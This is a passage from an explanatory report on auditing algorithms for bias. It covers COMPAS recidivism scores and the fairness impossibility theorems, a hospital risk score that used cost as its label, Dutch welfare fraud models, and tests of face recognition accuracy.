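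Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica studied people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed the two recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. But Broward County gave those scales to people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county's use of them. Flores and colleagues were right to criticize ProPublica's claim that the gap in risk between high and low scorers differed by race. That claim should be dropped, because a p-value of 0.058 is weak evidence with more than 10,000 defendants.

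Flores and colleagues again found higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white defendants. The rates were 42% and 22% at ProPublica's threshold, and 14% and 5% at the stricter one.

### A mistake in the data

All sides had used the same file, and it contained an error that nobody reported for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters had removed people assessed after that date if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did, which left 998 extra rearrested people in the file.

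Without them, the overall base rate drops from 45% to 36%, with declines from 51% to 43% among Black defendants and from 39% to 30% among white defendants. Predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. ProPublica's 61% becomes 52%, so COMPAS was a worse predictor than its critics had said. The violent-crime file has the same flaw, so the 20% is also too high.

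The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had much the same scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value is weaker, because the gap between the groups grows from four percentage points to six, still in the direction that favours Black defendants.

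### Chouldechova's identity

Two years before Barenstein found the error, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why a tool that passed Northpointe's test would fail ProPublica's. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that one equation relates the base rate *p*, the predictive value PPV, the false negative rate FNR and the false positive rate FPR. The equation takes four steps to derive.

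1. In a group of *n* people, *pn* have the outcome. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *pn*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags and wrong flags are a share 1 − PPV. So there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore *pn*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without the outcome. The *n* cancels.

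This gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 100 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 50 people have the outcome and the model flags 30 of them. Those 30 are 60% of all flags, so the model also wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 20/50 = 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so the model flags 18 of the 30 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 12 of the other 70, a false positive rate of 12/70 = 0.17.

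This calculation does not depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a judge. Any method that gives both groups the same predictive value and the same false negative rate will have unequal false positive rates when the base rates differ, unless it makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. Earlier scores from a rival tool fit this pattern. In a 2006 study that Larson and colleagues used as a model for their own tables, that tool wrongly classified 42.7% of Black men and 27.7% of white men as high risk.

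The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of the Broward gap the base rates can explain. Applying the overall predictive value (52%) and false negative rate (37%) to both groups, with Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, gives false positive rates of about 44% and 25%. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. So a tool with these overall values for both groups would have had nearly the same gap.

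The identity rules out equal false positive rates, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how well the tool predicts, and a better tool would have had a smaller gap. If the predictive value were 80% and the false negative rate 20% for both groups, the same base rates would give false positive rates of 15% and 9%.

### Three ways to close the gap

In the worked example, a developer could equalize the false positive rates by flagging fewer people in the first group until its rate falls to 0.17. If a flag must still be right 60% of the time, the model can flag only about 13 of the 50 people in that group with the outcome, so the group's false negative rate rises from 0.40 to 0.74. Chouldechova calculated that the same approach in Broward County would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 0.7. The developer could instead keep the false negative rates equal and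 let the false positive rates differ, as they did at the start of the example.

The third is to let the predictive values differ. If both error rates were 0.40 in both groups, the model would correctly flag 18 people in the second group and wrongly flag 28, so 39% of the flags there would be correct, compared with 60% in the first group. Chouldechova thought this might be the best choice in some cases, and noted that a court could achieve it by using a different threshold for each race. Setting thresholds by race would clearly be disparate treatment.

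### The theorem for whole scores

Flores and colleagues had objected that a threshold reduces a tool's degrees of risk to a yes-or-no answer. A second theorem, from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), needs no threshold. The paper treats scores as probabilities and sets out three conditions.

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6, 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
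- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal base rates. A short argument shows why. Let *a* be the average score of people with the outcome and *b* the average score of people without it. The balance conditions make *a* and *b* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

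*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, which rearranges to *b* = *p*(1 − *a* + *b*)

If this holds for two different values of *p*, the bracket must be zero, so *b* is 0 and *a* is 1. Everyone with the outcome then gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, which is perfect prediction.

The hundred defendants in the first section's table are an example of the usual case. If the two scores there mean a 60% and a 10% chance of a new arrest, the model is calibrated, but defendants with a new arrest have an average score of 0.55 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Those without one average 0.30 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

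Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. One sure way to meet them is then to give everybody the same score, which would be useless to a court.

### Whose errors count

A judge using risk scores needs them to be calibrated. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and 45% for Black ones, a judge would have to consider race to be accurate, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, which in Broward County was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. People who might become victims have more reason to care about false negatives.

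Chouldechova calculated how unequal false positive rates could affect sentences. If a court gave every flagged defendant the longest allowed penalty and everyone else the shortest, the average racial gap in penalties among people with no new arrest would be the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. With the Broward rates and penalties 12 months apart, Black defendants who were never rearrested would serve an average of about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. Some probation offices use scores to assign drug treatment or job training to people rated high risk, so a person wrongly rated low loses out on that help.

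One weakness of false positive rates as a measure of fairness is that they depend on who else is in the group. If the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents for trivial offences, and all of them had received low scores and not been arrested again, the Black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 29%. Heavy-handed policing would have made the tool look fairer without any change to the tool or to anyone's score.

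Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* lists more measures, including the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's table, that ratio is 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Choosing among these measures is a moral judgment about which mistakes are worse, and the theorems do not settle it. They do undercut the inference that a formula with unequal error rates must be defective. The unequal burden on Black defendants was real whatever its cause, but replacing COMPAS with another equally accurate, calibrated score would have left most of it in place.

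### Women and Hispanic defendants

The clearest failure in the Broward records concerned gender and got much less attention. Larson and colleagues estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. The scores were therefore not calibrated by gender, and a judge who read a woman's rating the same way as a man's would overestimate her risk. The test that Flores and colleagues recommend counts this as bias, but not the racial gap. Northpointe sold a version made for women, but Broward County did not use it. The remedy here is to take gender into account when calculating the score.

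The evidence on Hispanic defendants is mixed. ProPublica's regression found them about 30% less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score for general crime, and found no significant difference for violent crime. But *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which compared Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants in the same records, reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics. It warned that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for other groups. The two analyses measured different things, since a group's scores can be low on average and still predict poorly. The sample of Hispanic defendants is also small, because Black and white defendants made up 85% of the file and all other groups made up the remaining 15%.

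### COMPAS against lay people

If every method has to trade one kind of fairness against another, the case for using a model rests largely on accuracy. Dressel and Farid (2018) challenged that case in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to predict, from short descriptions, whether 50 Broward defendants would reoffend. The predictions were 62% accurate on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS.

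Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, replied that the experiment had made prediction easier for the human participants. Each description contained only facts known to predict crime, without the distracting material in a real case file. Participants were told after every answer whether they were right, feedback that judges almost never get, and they earned a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy. COMPAS still outperformed them by a small but statistically significant margin.

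Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions, they got almost the original result: people scored 64% and COMPAS 65%. When the task was to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants were later accused of, people scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it, and COMPAS scored 89%. The participants kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

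That 89% overstates how well COMPAS predicts, because predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been just as accurate. A better test is how well a method ranks people by risk. Lin and colleagues ran this test with records from another state and a rival tool called the LSI-R, measuring what share of the people who later returned to prison had been placed in the riskier half. Participants given detailed case descriptions and no feedback placed 58% of them there, barely better than chance. The LSI-R placed 74% there, and a statistical model the researchers fitted themselves placed 80%.

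Statistical tools do predict better than untrained people under conditions closer to a courtroom's. The result with two inputs is harder to dismiss. Lin and colleagues' model, which used only a handful of facts about each Broward defendant, reached 68% and beat COMPAS. In these records, at least, the secret formula was no more accurate than a short published one. Holsinger and colleagues argue that the longer questionnaire is still useful because probation officers can use the answers to find and address problems such as addiction.

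Barenstein's correction makes all the figures for general crime less impressive. In the corrected file, COMPAS is right 66% of the time, compared with 64% for a rule that flags nobody.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Every figure so far measures reoffending by new arrests, which Chouldechova calls a key limitation. According to the FBI statistics she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught, and some of those arrested may have been innocent.

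This matters most if police catch one group more often than another. In Barenstein's corrected file, the base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones. If the two groups had reoffended equally often, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones to produce that difference. A disparity of that size is plausible for some offences. Dressel and Farid, quoted by Holsinger and colleagues, note that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. ProPublica's count also included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, which police mostly discover by stopping people.

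Both sides of the dispute use arrests to measure reoffending. The equal predictive values reported by Northpointe and the calibration found by Flores and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that the scores reproduce uneven policing. If they do, ProPublica's false positive rates are also wrong, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing who reoffended but was not arrested.

A court could reduce the problem by predicting only violent arrests, since police have less choice about whether to pursue a robbery than marijuana possession. But this would leave fewer examples. Of the 6,454 people in ProPublica's file for violent crime, 736 had a new violent arrest, and only 206 of those were white.

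## Audits of health and welfare models with inside data

Outsiders could use the Broward court records to measure the racial gap in COMPAS's errors, but not to trace its cause. An auditor with inside access to a model can change a single input and see how much the score changes. If the auditor knows the label, meaning the outcome the model was trained to predict, they can also check whether the model predicts what its users think it does. If the files contain later outcomes that the developer did not use as the label, the auditor can check whether the label was a fair measure.

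### A hospital score that predicted bills

Many US hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited a commercial score of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

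The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results, which revealed a bias against Black patients that a count of the selected patients would have missed. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the top 3% of scores. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia were also more severe.

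The cause was the label, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The model predicted this cost from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

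### Two patients with the same illnesses

An invented example shows how a correct prediction of cost can be a biased prediction of need. Two women, A and B, each have four chronic illnesses. A sees her specialists regularly, but B goes less often because she works shifts and lives far from the clinic. A model predicts next year's spending as 80% of this year's plus $500 for each illness, and the hospital selects anyone whose predicted spending is above $10,000.

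| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
| Spending this year | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicted spending next year | $9,600 + $2,000 = $11,600 | $4,800 + $2,000 = $6,800 |
| Selected for extra help | Yes | No |

If next year's bills come to $11,600 and $6,800, the model's cost predictions were correct. Checking their accuracy will therefore not reveal a problem, even though the hospital has turned down the woman who was already getting less care.

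Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a series of swaps to estimate how many Black patients the real score had left out. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to reach this widely quoted figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance, and never moved a sicker white patient up.

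### Three labels, one set of inputs

For a more realistic test, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

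| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but made the model worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital would therefore have a reason to keep the old label if it wanted only to predict its spending, but not if it wanted to find the sickest patients. Even the new label is imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

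Doctors did little to correct for the score's bias. They had patients' records and could decide whom to enroll, and 19.2% of the people they enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

After finishing its analysis, the team contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers replaced the cost label with a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result describes the scores and does not measure how many more Black patients got help or whether the help improved their health.

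Checking a label does not require millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for choosing the least biased of the same three labels and reports a test of it on 1,024 patients.

### Later audits of clinical models

Whether a clinical model should use race seems to depend on what is wrong with its data. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a 2024 study, examined a model whose training data recorded family history less reliably for Black participants. Without race, the model underestimated their risk. Adding race improved its calibration and raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

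In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, adding race to a model made it miss more of the Black and Hispanic patients whom doctors later admitted. Without race, the model missed 35% of the white patients who were admitted, 46% of the Black patients and 51% of the Hispanic patients. With race, the white figure hardly changed, but the figure rose to 57% for Black patients and 61% for Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy stayed at 77%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

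The published rates imply that the hospitals admitted about 44% of white patients and 28% of Black patients. A model with race as an input can use that difference to lower the scores of Black patients near the threshold. Whether the lower scores are correct depends on whether doctors made the right admission decisions. If doctors sent home Black patients who needed a bed, the label contains those mistakes, and auditors cannot detect them from admission records alone.

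*Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites work by Vyas and colleagues on older kidney equations that adjusted for race on a false assumption. The equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in getting them onto transplant waiting lists.

In some audits, a learned model was less biased than the tools it would replace. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality*, from 2020, compared a learned model with three established scores for predicting death in hospital. Two of the scores, MEWS and SAPS II, had significantly different false negative rates by race. The researchers found no evidence of such a gap in the learned model or in the third score, APACHE. The learned model was also the most accurate of the four. One advantage of death over spending as a label is that hospitals record it whether or not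 the patient had good access to care.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays first and checks later, so a family can owe a large sum if officials reject its claim. Over six years the office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The repayment demands drove families into debt. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

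Official findings support a smaller role for an algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than the "leading role" that Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives it. The most detailed account of the model is the Dutch data protection authority's 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2013 the tax office used a machine-learning model that compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It considered several dozen facts, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see why the model had picked them. A high score could delay payment and lead to a request for documents, but officials decided what happened next.

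One input was whether the applicant was Dutch. The head of the benefits office told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. The office dropped the input in October 2018 because it no longer helped the predictions. The regulator judged its use unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model used citizenship instead of lawful residence.

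The model did not use dual nationality, though accounts of the scandal often mention it. It treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. Officials did look up applicants' nationalities, including second ones, when they investigated suspected fraud rings. In July 2013 one official requested a monthly list of applicants' nationalities to spot sudden increases, and in two investigations staff asked for all applicants of a particular nationality. None of this required a learned model, and the regulator found that using nationality to look for fraud was also discriminatory.

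At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,200 in six years, far fewer than the number of parents accused in the scandal. The actual number selected may have been higher, since the office also said it checked nearly every application with a score above 0.8.

Politicians had been demanding since 2011 that the government take a harder line on fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. A government advisory committee later concluded that the benefits office had deliberately exceeded the limits of enforcement. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that the authorities had been "blind to people, blind to justice", and blamed MPs and the press as well as the government, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

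The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analyzed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). That figure covers selection by officials as well as by the model. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

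### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Journalists obtained the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Investigators could visit homes and count toothbrushes to see who lived there. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, published with WIRED's reporting in 2023, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they tested the model.

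The city gave the reporters the model and its code but refused to release the training data. It sent charts of each input instead, and the reporters discovered that the chart files contained the data. The records had no names or addresses, but they listed 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, languages and caseworkers' comments on appearance.

Because they had access to the model, Braun and colleagues could run a paired test on thousands of people at once. They made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and changed nothing else. The model gave high scores to women 1.25 times as often as to men. In a similar test of language, high scores were 2.2 times as likely when everyone was listed as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as speaking good Dutch. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor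 of 1.7, but having one child, with everything else held constant, accounted for a factor of only 1.09. The rest came from other characteristics associated with parenthood. Turkish speakers were under-represented among high scorers, so not every minority did badly.

Age mattered most, but the training data provided hardly any basis for predictions about young people. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

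The reporters could not calculate error rates because the city withheld the labels. They could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether high-scoring women had broken the rules as often as high-scoring men. The ranking was also not very accurate. According to the city's own documents, it was 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken some rule, so the improvement would mean that only about 32% of investigations of flagged recipients found a violation.

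Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city used the model to choose whom to investigate, and those people could then lose benefits. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) overstates this by saying that the city used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people.

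### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such bias in Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2019 to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city left out gender, nationality and age, avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes, and used only 15 inputs and a type of model whose workings people can follow. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council wanted the project stopped, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025.

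The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether a caseworker judged that the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgment was subjective. Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, from before the city tried to correct it.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
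| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 67% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants when judged by predictive value, but against non-Dutch applicants by the other measures. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

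To do that, the data scientists reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others in fitting the model. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 applicants with non-Western nationalities and 40 of 100 with Western ones. In the non-Western group, each of the 60 problem cases would count as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, which gives a weighted split of 50 to 50. In the Western group, each of the 40 problem cases would count as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83, which gives the same split. The reweighted data then give the model much less basis for treating facts associated with a foreign nationality as signs of a problem.

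The first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants. In tests after the reweighting, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. However, the gap in predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, still stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

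In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the other direction.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |
| By gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The pilot was small for measuring such gaps. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would amount to about 26 people, and some of that could be chance. The model more clearly failed to reduce the number of investigations, as the city had wanted. It increased them, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports traces part of this failure to the training data, in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, although caseworkers normally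 flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports has no comparable explanation for why the bias changed direction.

The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The team wanted about another year of testing, but the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, objected that the city had also chosen a biased process by doing this. The Pulitzer Center notes that the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human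 bias.

### Sweden and France

Lighthouse Reports has also examined the fraud model of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. The European AI & Society Fund, which helps fund the newsroom, says the analysis found discrimination against women, migrants, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners. Many of the same groups scored high in Rotterdam, whereas Dutch applicants fared worse in Amsterdam's pilot. France's family benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners there are taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

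### Owners who refuse access

The audited systems are not a random sample, so the published cases can't establish whether undisclosed models are better or worse. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. Amsterdam opened its files because it was confident that its model was fair, but privacy law still kept reporters from seeing individual records, so city staff ran the tests for them. When Amnesty International studied Denmark's welfare models, the contractor NNIT withheld information about its contracts, citing confidentiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

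Audits of health and welfare models with inside data were still rare in 2026. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examined five years of decisions at a public employment agency, found few independent evaluations of systems that governments use. In medicine, a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* found that only 5 of 84 studies of decision tools for surgery reported any analysis of fairness between groups. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had checked whether it worked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

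Inside data also leave out people the institution has no records of. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, and a fraud model scores only people who claim benefits. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not instead build a model to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

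## Accuracy tests of face recognition

People who test face recognition know who is in each photograph, so the error rates they report are more trustworthy than those in the welfare audits. But police use worse photographs and larger databases than the tests do, and an officer decides what to do with a match.

### Guessing gender, checking a face and searching a database

The term "face recognition" covers several tasks. A program that guesses gender puts a face into a category without identifying the person. A passport gate compares one face with one photograph and decides whether they show the same person. Police searching a database compare one face with every photograph on file and get back the closest matches.

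To compare two faces, the software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score from the two lists. Two photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of two different people. If the two sets of scores overlap, any threshold for a match will accept some false matches or miss some true ones.

Searching a database is much more likely to produce a false match than checking a single photograph. Suppose the software mistakes one pair of strangers in a million for the same person. A passport gate compares an impostor with one photograph, so it would accept about one impostor in a million. A search of 180,000 photographs makes 180,000 comparisons. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^180,000, or about 16%. A search of 19 million photographs would produce 19 false matches on average.

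The false positive rate for searches is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. The false negative rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them.

### *Gender Shades* and the re-audit

The best-known test in this field measured how accurately programs guessed gender from photographs of faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two sets of photographs that developers used to test their programs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of the other. Such a set can hide a high error rate on darker-skinned faces. If a program gets 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 30% of darker-skinned faces wrong, its overall error rate on the second set is only 5%.

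Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set of photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, balanced by gender and skin type. They graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They then tested gender-classification programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, where random guessing would give about 50%. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

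In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second audit of the same three companies. All three had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, to under 2% for Microsoft and about 17% for IBM. The audit also tested Amazon's program, which misidentified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces, and that it advised police to use a 99% confidence threshold for matches. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product should doubt that its others are free of bias.

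Amazon was right that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces. A gender guess involves no database or second photograph, so the 34.7% error rate is not a rate of mistaken identity. Buolamwini's reply is a good reason to test the matching software, but it is not enough to predict the results. The figures are also old, and the improvement within about a year shows how quickly a vendor can make them obsolete.

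### Tests by the US standards institute

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how accurately algorithms match faces. According to *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, NIST found that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. NIST's main report on the subject, from 2019, covered 189 algorithms. Most produced more false positives for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. This suggests that the mix of faces in the training data is part of the cause. False negative rates differed much less between groups.

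CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports on the top-performing system as of March 2025. Its false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are two narrow groups, and it is hard to judge the risk from a ratio without knowing the rates themselves. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable at a passport gate but not in a search of millions of photographs.

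### The test of the UK police database

UK police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take when they detain somebody. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of their Cognitec software. The government published the full results that December in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

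The test used 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras. The youngest were police cadets. Each volunteer had a custody-style photograph and several casual ones, including selfies. The laboratory built a database by mixing the custody-style photographs with about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's police, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 with the volunteer's own photograph removed.

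With no threshold, the top result was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the person is not in the database, so the laboratory tried five thresholds.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
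| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

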